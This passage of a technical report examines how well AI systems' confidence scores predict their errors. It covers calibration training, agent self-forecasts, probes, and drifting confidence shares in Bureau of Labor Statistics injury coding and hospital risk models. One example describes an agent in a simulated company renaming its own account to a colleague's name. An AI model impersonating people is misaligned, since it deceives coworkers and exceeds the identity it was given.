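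These are large gains, but the method requires access to the model's internals and averages 50 confidence figures for every question. An operator with that access could chart the probe's estimate instead. Steering is more useful when people read the model's stated confidence and act on it.

Zhao and colleagues steered the components they had found and cut the calibration error on trivia questions from 0.49 to 0.11 in a Qwen model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in a Llama model. But a low calibration error doesn't make confidence scores useful for finding mistakes, and the Llama results hint at this problem. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The steering strength with a calibration error of 0.02 had a worse Brier score (0.161) than a gentler one with an error of 0.06 (0.146), so the stronger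 steering had probably removed some useful variation in the confidence scores.

Training can restore variation in a model's stated confidence, but only if it includes examples of low confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) showed this by accident with Gemma 3 4B, whose stated confidence initially had an AUROC of 0.55. Cacioli had the model answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each and set a target confidence for each question, from 5% if no answer was right to 95% if all ten were. He then trained the model to state these targets.

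The preregistered plan limited the training data to questions on which the model's most common answer was right. AUROC fell to 0.51 and accuracy dropped by 7.6 points, which met the plan's criterion for stopping. The filter had removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low confidence targets, so the model had learned to write "95%" every time.

In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli trained the model again without the filter. The AUROC reached 0.77 on new questions, compared with 0.70 for a score based on token probabilities. The model now almost always wrote either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the answers it rated at 5% and on 77% of those it rated at 95%. When he shuffled the targets among the questions, the AUROC was 0.50, so the improvement came from the targets and not from the extra training.

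The high-confidence share became far more informative as a result. Of 1,000 new questions, 498 got a score of 95%, and the model answered 49.7% of the 1,000 correctly. The two figures nearly match because about as many wrong answers got high scores (114) as right answers got low ones (110). Average thresholded confidence relies on the same balance. The share would now also respond to changes in accuracy. About 78% of correct answers and 23% of wrong ones scored high, so if those fractions held, a 20-point fall in accuracy would lower the share by about 11 points.

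This result needs replication because it comes from one training run on one small model. Accuracy on trivia still fell by 7.5 points, and the AUROC was only 0.62 on MMLU, which wasn't in the training data.

Other experiments with calibration training also found larger errors on unfamiliar material. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* tests a method called CalibSFT on models that reason at length, using a score that combines stated confidence with agreement among several answers. The training reduced the score's calibration error from 17.6 to 9.7 points on benchmarks like the training data and from 30.5 to 18.2 points on others. The error on unfamiliar benchmarks after training was still larger than the error on familiar ones without the training.

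In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudever trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. They tested each model on topics left out of its training. Before training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73, using a confidence score from a probe instead of a number the model wrote.

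Yax and colleagues then compared the trained score with output consistency, which measures how strongly a model concentrates on a single option, right or wrong. With $M$ options and $H$ as the entropy of the model's probabilities, it is

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M} .$$

A model that assigns 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three has an accuracy of 0.01 on that question but a consistency of 0.88.

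On arithmetic, where the test topics were close to the training topics, one Qwen model's score correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions, where the topics differed more, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.94. Most models' scores also correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy on the science and medical questions. On topics further from the training data, the score therefore mainly measured whether the model would keep giving the same answer, and it was far too high on questions where the model reliably picked a wrong option.

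Calibration training could therefore make the share useful to an operator on familiar cases but fail on new kinds of case. The failures would be hard to notice because repeated errors would score high. More training on the new topics should help, but it requires labelled cases from those topics.

### The strongest models of late 2026

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in developers' technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The evidence on strong models therefore comes mainly from outside researchers.

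Radiology is a high-stakes setting for testing stated confidence. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025) describes the first version of a benchmark that the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India released in September 2025. The second version, RadLE 2.0, tests 16 models on 200 cases and compares the models with a panel of radiologists. Each model must rate its confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, many of the models gave wrong findings with full confidence. Allowing the models to abstain was evidently not enough to make them do so when they should have.

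The strongest models differ widely in how they use the confidence scale. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) gave agents questions to research in two versions, one clean and one with the evidence buried. The table is calculated from its results, grouped by confidence band, and leaves out replies without a confidence number.

| Model and version | Answers | Share at 90% or above | Average confidence | Accuracy |
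|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, clean | 123 | 79% | 92% | 89% |
| Claude Fable 5, buried | 118 | 69% | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, clean | 123 | 100% | 98.5% | 83% |

GPT-5.6-sol was as saturated as the small models. It stated confidence of 90% or above for every clean answer, and 21 of those answers were wrong. An organisation that switched from Fable 5 to GPT-5.6-sol would have seen its share of high-confidence answers rise by 21 points while accuracy fell by 6. Within Fable 5, the share correctly fell when the evidence was buried. It dropped by 10 points, while accuracy dropped by 9 and average confidence by only 4. With about 120 answers per version, chance could account for several points of each change.

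Strong models don't always overstate their confidence. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to name the author of a piece of writing, a task so hard that even the best models were usually wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Wrong answers at 80% or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27.0% | 17.5% | 0.3% of all answers |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 16.7% | 23.0% | 3.1% |
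| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8% | 22.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 13.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5% | 43% | 5.1% |

Fable 5.2 understated its accuracy by nearly 10 points, whereas its predecessor had overstated it by 8 points on the buried evidence. The same correction would not work for both, so an operator has to recheck calibration for each new model and task. Most of these models also stated low confidence on a task that was hard for them, unlike the small models that Cacioli and Karmakar tested.

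Saturation doesn't occur in every large model, although both Kumaran and the researchers who tested GPT-5.6-sol saw it in Gemma 4 31B. A commercial system has shown a preference for its own answers, and several large reasoning models have shown the link between confidence and commitment. The findings about internal components come from open models, most with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Outsiders can't run the same tests on Claude or GPT models because they can't see those models' internal activity.

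Language models have some ability to rank problems by how likely they are to solve them, even when nobody has solved those problems before. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the other 87. Its probabilities had an AUROC of 0.71, which is respectable given that the model had already left out the problems it thought it would probably fail to settle.

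## Experiments on agents that forecast their own success

A language model's confidence score for a single answer refers to that answer. An agent takes many steps, so its score could mean the chance that its next action is right, that its current attempt will succeed, or that it can do the task at all, and these chances can differ widely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

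Checking for a reply is reasonable, so a high score for each of those steps would have been defensible. But the attempt was almost certain to fail, and an operator who charted only the step scores would not have seen that. A fresh attempt might have succeeded easily.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each 98% reliable. If every step must succeed and the errors are independent, the chance of completing the task is

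$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67 .$$

An agent that correctly gave each step a score of 0.98 would have a high-confidence share of 100% at a threshold of 0.9, but would fail a third of its tasks. Ord applied similar reasoning to working days in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and its risk of failure is constant, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

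An agent's success on one job is rarely independent of its success on the others. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents chains of up to 20 linked jobs in simulated web services. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 94.9% of the jobs when it did them separately. If the jobs were independent, it would complete about 35% of the 20-job chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap arises because the grading doesn't check every intermediate job in a chain. Wan and colleagues also think a model that handles the early jobs in a chain tends to handle the later ones.

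Suppose an agent's tasks each take 20 steps, and each step is 99% reliable on half of the tasks and 90% reliable on the other half. The agent would complete 82% of the easier tasks and 12% of the harder ones, or 47% overall. Using the average step reliability of 94.5% for every task would give an estimate of only 32%.

The same example shows why it is hard to tell whether an agent becomes more reliable during a task. At the first step, 5.5% of runs fail. At the 21st, only 2.2% of the remaining runs fail, because most of them are on easier tasks. The risk within each task never changed. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates at different task lengths can't establish that agents' risk of failure declines during a task, a conclusion Ord reached in 2026. The same success rates could come from a constant or even rising risk. Repeated runs of each task give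 more information but also require assumptions.

Errors can also cause further errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that this happens in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that the mistake typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A language model did the annotation, so these figures are approximate. They suggest that many later steps depend on one early mistake, and multiplying the scores for individual steps ignores this dependence. Asking the agent for the chance that the whole attempt will succeed avoids this problem, if the agent can estimate it.

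### Forecasts before, during and after coding

In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues tested how well agents forecast their own success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to existing software. The average change was 107 lines across four files. Three models attempted the tasks. For each attempt, a separate agent built on the same model forecast whether it would succeed. The forecasting agent could read the code but not run it.

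The table shows the average forecasts, with their AUROC in brackets. The last column comes from a different prompt, which told the agent to look for bugs before giving its forecast.

| Model | Tasks solved | Before the work | After the work | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
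| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Gemini agents succeeded 22% of the time but predicted 77% success after finishing the work. With the ordinary review prompt, 72% of failed attempts across the three models received a forecast of at least 70%. An organisation that accepted every change that met that threshold would have accepted faulty code for about half of all tasks.

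For all three models, forecasts made before the task distinguished successes from failures slightly better than forecasts made after it, even though the agent had less information. The differences are not statistically significant, but one possible explanation is that plausible code raises the agent's confidence even when the code is wrong. In one task, the agent initially estimated a 45% chance of success because it might not find the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing the finished code, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

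Kaddour and colleagues also asked for forecasts a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each run. Between the first and last of these forecasts, average confidence fell from 67% to 47% for GPT and from 58% to 17% for Claude. It fell about equally for successes and failures, so the drop was almost useless for telling them apart. A chart that combined forecasts from different stages would dip whenever more runs were near their end, regardless of their chances of success.

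Prompting the models to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at about twice the cost. GPT's forecasts fell by 11 points on successful attempts and 12 on failed ones, so the prompt lowered the forecasts without making them better at ranking successes above failures. Ordinary recalibration with known outcomes reduced GPT's error further, to 0.01. Claude's forecasts fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, which suggests that the search found some real faults, although chance could explain the difference.

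Even after recalibration, GPT's forecasts would hardly distinguish successes from failures, so their average would barely move if the agent started failing more often.

### When an agent's confidence becomes informative

Confidence doesn't always fall during a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* asked ten models for a forecast after every action on 500 easier coding tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten were significantly better at telling successes from failures after finishing than at the first step. In this study, the agent doing the task also made the forecasts, whereas Kaddour and colleagues used a separate agent, which may partly explain the different trends.

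Agents doing web research can forecast their success much better at the end of a task than halfway through. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer difficult questions by searching the web and give a confidence score at each step. Halfway through, stated confidence had an average AUROC of only 0.60, and token probabilities did no better. At the last step, stated confidence reached 0.85.

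The likely reason is that agents often abandon one line of search for another. On BrowseComp, one of the benchmarks, they did so in 87% of runs. Early confidence scores therefore often apply to a search unrelated to the final answer. An operator of a similar system should chart only the last score from each run. That score would still need recalibration, because it averaged 65% while only 31% of the runs succeeded.

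On TerminalBench, where agents work by typing commands into a computer, three of the models reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. Seeing the results of their commands may have helped these agents, since the reviewers in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues could only read the code. But any of these AUROCs could be high only because some tasks are harder than others.

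### Hard tasks and failing attempts

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two coding tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a monitor gives every attempt at the easier task a score of 0.9 and every attempt at the harder one 0.1, without looking at the attempts.

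There are 10 successes and 10 failures, so AUROC compares 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, a success on the easier task correctly outranks a failure on the harder one. In 18 pairs, both attempts are at the same task and have the same score, so each pair counts as half. In the last pair, a failure on the easier task wrongly outranks a success on the harder one. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, even though the monitor can't distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task.

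The researchers found the same effect in large collections of repeated attempts. The table shows results from about 80,000 coding runs.

| Information used | AUROC across all runs | AUROC within the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the model on the task | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Agent's first 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Agent's first 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Failures of stronger agents were harder to predict. Among 17 models in another collection, AUROC within the same task was 0.83 for the weakest model, but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. In simulations with one coding model, stopping bad runs early became worthwhile only when AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

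A score that reflects only task difficulty can still help an operator decide which tasks to give to a person or a stronger model, and its average should fall when the mix of tasks becomes harder. But if a software update breaks a tool and the agent starts failing at tasks it used to solve, a score based on the task description won't change.

If an agent performs the same job repeatedly, a monitor built for that job might do better. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), simple classifiers trained on a handful of attempts with known outcomes reached AUROCs of up to 0.95 when judging new attempts at the same task, but they didn't work on other tasks.

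### Training confidence on the final outcome

An agent can also learn to make better forecasts. In October 2026, Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small Qwen model to state its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. In the main experiment, the agent played ALFWorld:

1. The agent attempts each task six times and states its confidence $c$ at every step.
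2. When an attempt ends, every step in it receives the same outcome, $Y = 1$ for success or $Y = 0$ for failure.
3. Each step earns a confidence reward of $1 - (c - Y)^2$, alongside rewards for success and for writing the number in the right format.

The confidence reward encourages honest forecasts. If an attempt has a 20% chance of success, reporting a confidence of 0.2 gives an average reward of 0.84, the highest possible, while reporting 0.9 gives an average of 0.35.

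Hathidara tried four versions of the reward, each with an added term to keep the scores from bunching together. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The agent succeeded in 20% of attempts, but because failed attempts last longer, successful ones made up only 5.7% of all steps.

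Ranking also improved somewhat, with AUROC over the first three steps of each attempt rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. To find out why, Hathidara made separate comparisons between tasks and between attempts at the same task. The agent had learned to recognise from its first step which tasks it would probably fail. It had not measurably improved at telling failing attempts from successful ones at the same task, but only 15 to 20 tasks had both outcomes and could show such an improvement.

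In a second text game, TextWorld, the trained agent did become better at distinguishing attempts that would succeed from those that would fail in the first three steps, but this gain disappeared over the full run. Such training could help an operator decide which tasks to give an agent, but it provides much weaker support for stopping an attempt under way.

### Probes that predict success

An operator with access to a model's internal activity doesn't have to rely on what the agent writes. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, September 2026) tested two probes on three small coding models. The tasks involved shell commands (Bash), database queries (SQL) and Python functions, and each allowed at most ten turns. One probe measures how the internal activity changes over the run. The other averages the activity at the end of each action, compresses the average to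 64 numbers and uses them to estimate the chance of success.

The researchers compared the probes with two baselines, both adjusted using known outcomes. One uses the average token probability, and the other uses 48 measurements of how token probabilities vary over the run. The table shows the AUROCs for the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters.

| Source of the score | Bash | SQL | Python |
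|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Pattern of token probabilities | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Changes in internal activity | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Internal activity at actions | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The probe that reads activity at actions beat both baselines in eight of the nine combinations of model and task type, but it wasn't always the best calibrated. For a DeepSeek model on Python tasks, the average token probability had a lower calibration error than the probe (0.002 versus 0.04) but also a lower AUROC (0.52 versus 0.78).

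Mammen and colleagues didn't compare the probes with stated confidence, so the results don't show whether reading internal activity is better than asking the agent. They also used one attempt per task, so the probes may have learned mainly to recognise hard tasks. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 after one round of a crafting game, but Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suspect that early results like this often reflect task difficulty. Their own probes averaged only 0.51 in comparisons between attempts at the same coding task. A probe could still improve a chart of overall success if the operator has enough known outcomes to train it.

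### From test tasks to working agents

Experiments on text games are the least like office work. The worlds are small, the goals are fixed and a program checks whether the agent has won. SWE-bench tasks are closer because they involve real software, but success still means passing a set of tests. There may be no comparable check for a reply to a customer's complaint or a market analysis, and two competent people might disagree about whether the agent succeeded.

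Tasks also differ in the feedback agents get while working. The evaluator METR noted in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that agents struggled in "messier" environments, where feedback was unclear or they had to seek out information. Agents have improved greatly since then, but good forecasts on tasks with clear error messages are weak evidence that agents will forecast well on tasks without them.

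Mistakes can also be harder to undo at work than in experiments. Li and colleagues found that restarting a research task when the agent's final confidence was low worked better than intervening partway through. Their agents only searched and read web pages, so a restart used little more than computing time. An agent that has already paid an invoice can't safely start again, even if its final forecast is accurate.

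## Records of systems in use

Records of working systems show that changes such as a new rule, model or classification can move the share of high-confidence decisions by 20 percentage points or more without necessarily changing accuracy. The share can also be nearly the same for tasks with quite different accuracy. The most detailed example here comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which uses AI to classify descriptions of workplace injuries and publishes the share of codes it assigns automatically.

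### The injury coder

The bureau's Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses collects hundreds of thousands of short descriptions from employers each year. In a sample description, a sanitation worker mopping a gym floor slips and breaks an arm. Before the bureau can count the janitors who broke an arm at work, someone has to convert the descriptions into standard codes. Each case gets up to six codes, for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event (a fall), the source (the floor) and any secondary source. *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives* (Measure, 2014) puts the first round of coding at 25,000 hours of staff time a year. Measure, an economist at the bureau, later led much of the work to automate it.

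The system learns from cases that staff have already coded. For each new description it picks the most probable code, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics accepts that code if the model's confidence exceeds a preset threshold. People code the rest. The share of codes assigned automatically is therefore the share whose confidence exceeded the threshold, except where the bureau sets the threshold aside, as it did for COVID-19.

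### Choosing thresholds against expert codes

To choose a threshold, the bureau needed cases with codes it could trust. According to *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017), it took 1,000 random cases from 2011, hid the original codes and had three experts in different regions code each case independently. Experts in the national office then settled the disagreements.

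On average, two experts gave the same code only 70.4% of the time, so there were many disagreements to settle. Some descriptions have no obvious code. For example, the job title "firefighter/paramedic" fits two occupations, but the rules allow only one. The final codes are the best ground truth the bureau has, but another panel might have coded cases like this differently.

*Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, a 2019 set of slides by Measure, describes how the bureau used these cases to look for the confidence threshold that gave the best overall quality. At each threshold it tried, from 0 to 100%, the bureau took the model's code where the confidence was above the threshold and the staff's original code elsewhere, then compared the combined set with the experts' codes.

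Splitting the cases between the model and staff can produce more correct codes than either would alone. Suppose the model codes 750 of the 1,000 cases correctly: 595 of the 700 above some confidence threshold and 155 of the 300 below it. If staff code those 300 instead and get 180 right, the total rises to 775.

A threshold chosen this way separates cases where the model is more likely than a person to be right from cases where it is less likely. The threshold can be low. Staff matched the experts on only 52% of event codes, so the best threshold for events would be 0.52 if the model's scores were calibrated and staff did equally well on every case. For body parts, where staff were right 84% of the time, it would be 0.84. People probably do worse on the cases where the model also does worse, which would lower the best thresholds further. Measure's slides don't give the thresholds that the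 bureau chose.

The table shows how often each method matched the experts when it coded every case. The staff figures include the bureau's usual reviews and automatic checks.

| Code | Staff | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68% | 75% | 79% |
| Nature of injury | 80% | 88% | 91% |
| Body part | 84% | 88% | 92% |
| Event | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| Source | 63% | 67% | 76% |
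| Secondary source | 79% | no model | 85% |

These averages depend mostly on common codes. For occupation, the neural network's average F1 score, which counts a rare occupation as much as a common one, was only 56%. That figure is rough because the classification has about 800 occupations, many of which can appear at most once in 1,000 cases.

The slides also state that the model's predicted probabilities roughly equal the true ones, which would make the scores calibrated, but they give no figures. Nor do they report the accuracy of the codes above the thresholds, the number a reader of the published shares would most want.

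### Ten years of published shares

The next table shows selected years from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*. The last column is the simple average of the six shares.

| Year | Occupation | Nature | Body part | Source | Secondary source | Event | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 2017 | 77% | 70% | 68% | 46% | 0% | 46% | 51% |
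| 2018 | 86% | 94% | 93% | 74% | 0% | 59% | 68% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 91% | 71% | 91% | 73% | 85% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 50% | 73% | 66% | 66% |
| 2021 | 81% | 95% | 91% | 94% | 93% | 95% | 92% |
| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 95% | 92% | 94% | 93% | 92% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 84% | 79% | 81% | 81% |

The bureau describes the system's growth as a rise from 26% of occupation codes in 2014 to about 85% of all codes in 2019, which compares two different measures. The share of occupation codes rose from 26% to 90%, and the average share across all codes rose from 4% to 85%.

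Policy probably drove much of the early growth. The bureau used logistic regression throughout 2014 to 2017, yet the occupation share rose from 26% to 77%. In 2014 the system assigned no injury codes at all, although Measure's tests that year had already found that the best models were about as accurate as trained staff, or better. In later slides, he advises moving slowly and keeping people involved. The zeros in the table therefore mean that the bureau had not yet used a model for that task, rather than that a model had low confidence.

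In 2018 the bureau switched to a neural network, and the share for nature of injury rose from 70% to 94%. In the 2017 test, the network was only about 3 points more accurate on this code. The rest of the increase could have come from new thresholds or a different spread of scores.

Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019) presents a similar figure, 85% of the main codes, as the share that the bureau has automated. The figure is a good measure of automation because it counts the codes that staff no longer assign, but it would overstate the hours saved if the cases left for people take longer than average.

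### A rule for COVID cases

In 2020 the average share coded by the model fell from 85% to 66%. The bureau says this was because staff coded by hand every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona", since such cases were new and common. A model trained on earlier injuries had no examples of the disease and might have given a wrong code with high confidence, so selecting cases by keyword was safer than relying on the confidence threshold. The fall isn't evidence that the model had become less accurate on the cases it still coded.

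However, the rule can't explain the whole pattern. The share for events fell by about a tenth, from 73% to 66%, while the share for sources fell by almost a third, from 71% to 50%. If the rule had removed the same cases from all six tasks and nothing else had changed, every share would have fallen by the same proportion.

The system assigned 73% of nature codes, so at most 27% of cases can have been COVID cases sent to staff under the rule. If the true share was 20%, the system would have assigned 81% of occupation codes in the remaining cases, down from 90% the year before, and about 83% of event codes, up from 73%. Something else must have changed, perhaps the thresholds, the model or the mix of injuries, but the published figures don't show what it was.

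By 2021 the average had recovered to 92%. The bureau had added COVID cases to the training data and adopted a new type of model. It had also begun to collect details of injuries that led only to lighter duties or a job transfer, which changed the mix of incoming cases. Because all three changes happened in one year, nobody can tell from the shares how much each contributed, or whether accuracy rose.

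### A new classification in 2023

In 2023 the share for nature of injury fell from 95% to 72%. That year the bureau introduced a new version of its injury classification, which governs every code except occupation. All five injury shares fell, by 8 to 23 points, while the occupation share rose from 83% to 89%. The new classification is the most likely cause, because a general fault in the model or the incoming text would probably have lowered the occupation share too.

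This is an inference, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' table gives no reasons. A possible counterexample is that the occupation share rose from 86% to 90% in 2019, the year the bureau adopted a new occupation classification. The occupation codes may have been easier to convert than the injury codes, whose 2023 revision the bureau calls comprehensive.

A new classification is a concept shift because the same description now has a different correct code. If the bureau had kept using the old model, the model would have kept assigning old codes to similar injuries with similar confidence, and the share would probably have stayed near 95%.

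The share probably fell because the bureau knew about the change and acted on it. It had to convert its training data to the new codes. In 2017 Measure warned that a new classification might leave too few examples to train on and force a return to hand coding. A retrained model with fewer good examples could well be less confident, or the bureau could have held back some codes as a precaution. The 2023 fall may be a sign of good maintenance, but it doesn't show whether the 72% of codes the system still assigned were more or less accurate than the 95% it assigned the year before. The expert codes for the 1,000 test cases used the old classification, so the bureau would need new expert codes to find out.

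### Two shares near 90%

The published shares of codes assigned automatically and the 2017 test together give a rough idea of how accurate those codes could have been. In 2019 the system assigned 90% of occupation codes and 91% of body-part codes. From 2018 to 2020 the bureau used a neural network of the kind tested in 2017. In that test, the network got 78.6% of occupations and 91.9% of body parts right when it coded everything.

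Suppose the network did equally well in 2019. Of every 1,000 occupation codes it proposed, 786 would be right and 900 would pass the threshold. Even if all 786 correct codes passed, only 87% of the automatic codes would be right. If all 100 codes below the threshold were correct, 76% of the automatic codes would be right.

For body parts, 919 of every 1,000 proposed codes would be correct and 910 would pass the threshold. In the worst case, all 90 codes below the threshold would be correct, leaving 829 correct codes among the 910 that passed, or 91%.

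The two shares differ by one point, but the automatic body-part codes would be at least 91% correct and the automatic occupation codes at most 87%. These limits are approximate, because a test of 1,000 cases has a margin of error of 2 or 3 points and the 2019 cases may have been easier or harder than those of 2011. On these figures, at least one in eight automatic occupation codes would still differ from the experts' choice. This needn't be a bad result for the bureau, because staff differed from the experts on almost one in three.

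### Outside tests of occupation coders

Researchers outside the bureau have tested similar programs. NIOCCS, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, and SOCcer, built for studies of disease, both turn job descriptions into occupation codes with a confidence score. *Efficiency of Autocoding Programs for Converting Job Descriptors into Standard Occupational Classification*, presented by Evanoff, Buckner-Petty and Dale in 2018, compared both programs' codes with independent hand coding of job descriptions from two existing health studies.

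They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. If a program and a person agree on 80% of cases and chance would give 20%, kappa is 0.75. The table gives the minimum kappa that the researchers report for each comparison.

| Program and study | People given a detailed code | Kappa, broad group | Kappa, detailed occupation |
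|---|---|---|---|
| NIOCCS 2, study A | 44% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| NIOCCS 2, study B | 43% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| SOCcer 1, study A | 100% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| SOCcer 1, study B | 100% | 0.6 | 0.3 |

NIOCCS gave a detailed code to almost the same share of people in both studies, but it agreed with the hand coding much less in the second. Someone who tracked only that share would have missed the difference in agreement.

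Agreement rose with the confidence score for both programs, so the scores helped separate better codes from worse ones. This supports using the scores to decide which codes a person should check. The published abstract gives no figures for separate confidence levels, so it can't show whether a score of 0.9 means 90% agreement.

*Determining occupation for National Violent Death Reporting System records* (Davis, Peek-Asa and colleagues, 2021) compared two coding programs with death certificates for people who died by suicide between 2010 and 2017. Kappa for the broad occupation group was above 0.7, but agreement varied with race, ethnicity and type of occupation, so a change in the mix of cases could lower accuracy.

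NIOCCS has changed since the 2018 test. According to a University of New Hampshire guide, version 3 used rules and version 4 uses machine learning trained on millions of earlier records. The guide describes version 4 as a dramatic improvement, but raises the question of how a researcher can be certain that it has coded a dataset adequately. Researchers can't use the 2018 results to answer that question, because the test covered version 2.

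### Hospital models that rank well but drift

Hospital risk models estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a condition, and many show an alert when that risk passes a threshold. The alert rate resembles a high-confidence share, except that the threshold applies to the risk rather than to confidence. A patient with a 3% risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, can trigger an alert even though sepsis is unlikely.

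*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) shows how the alert rate can change even when the condition has not become more common. The researchers, many of them from the software company Dedalus HealthCare, trained models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals. They then ran the models retrospectively on records from later years, so no clinician saw the alerts. The table shows the sepsis results from one of the hospitals, in Nürtingen.

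| Year | Stays with sepsis | Stays with an alert | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.67% | 11.86% | 0.963 |
| 2019 | 1.49% | 13.12% | 0.964 |
| 2020 | 1.24% | 14.65% | 0.955 |
| 2021 | 1.66% | 17.17% | 0.956 |

Sepsis was as common in 2021 as in 2018, and the model ranked patients almost as well, but alerts were 45% more frequent. Even if the model caught every case of sepsis, at most 14% of alerts in 2018 and 10% in 2021 could have been for patients who had it.

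The ranking of patients can stay the same while this happens. Suppose the model's predicted odds of sepsis rise by half for every patient. A patient whose predicted risk was 2% now has a predicted risk of about 3%, which is above the model's threshold of 2.67%, but the order of the patients hasn't changed.

The researchers link the extra alerts to patient records that contained more observations each year. Records at the other hospital, in Bad Oeynhausen, also grew, but its sepsis alert rate stayed between 12% and 13%. The calibration curves for sepsis and delirium shifted at Nürtingen, while those for kidney injury were stable at both hospitals, possibly because the researchers identified kidney injury from laboratory criteria and the other two conditions from diagnosis codes entered at discharge. Coding habits can change, so some of the apparent drift may have been in the diagnosis labels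 used as ground truth rather than in the model.

The shift may not have mattered much to clinicians. The researchers found no significant change between years in the net benefit of acting on the alerts, a measure that weighs cases caught against false alarms. An operator would still want to know about the extra alerts, because staff who see too many may start to ignore them.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, describes a study of seven kidney injury models over nine years. The models' ability to rank patients by risk remained stable, but their calibration worsened because the rate of kidney injury and its relation to the patient data changed. The review doesn't specify whether the models were in use at the time.

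Label shift, where a condition becomes more common but looks the same, can be enough to make a model's risk scores wrong without changing how they rank patients. Suppose sepsis rises from 10% of patients to 20%. Everyone's odds are then multiplied by 2.25, so the ranking stays the same. But a patient whose risk would have been 30% now has a risk of 49%, and without recalibration the model still gives 30%.

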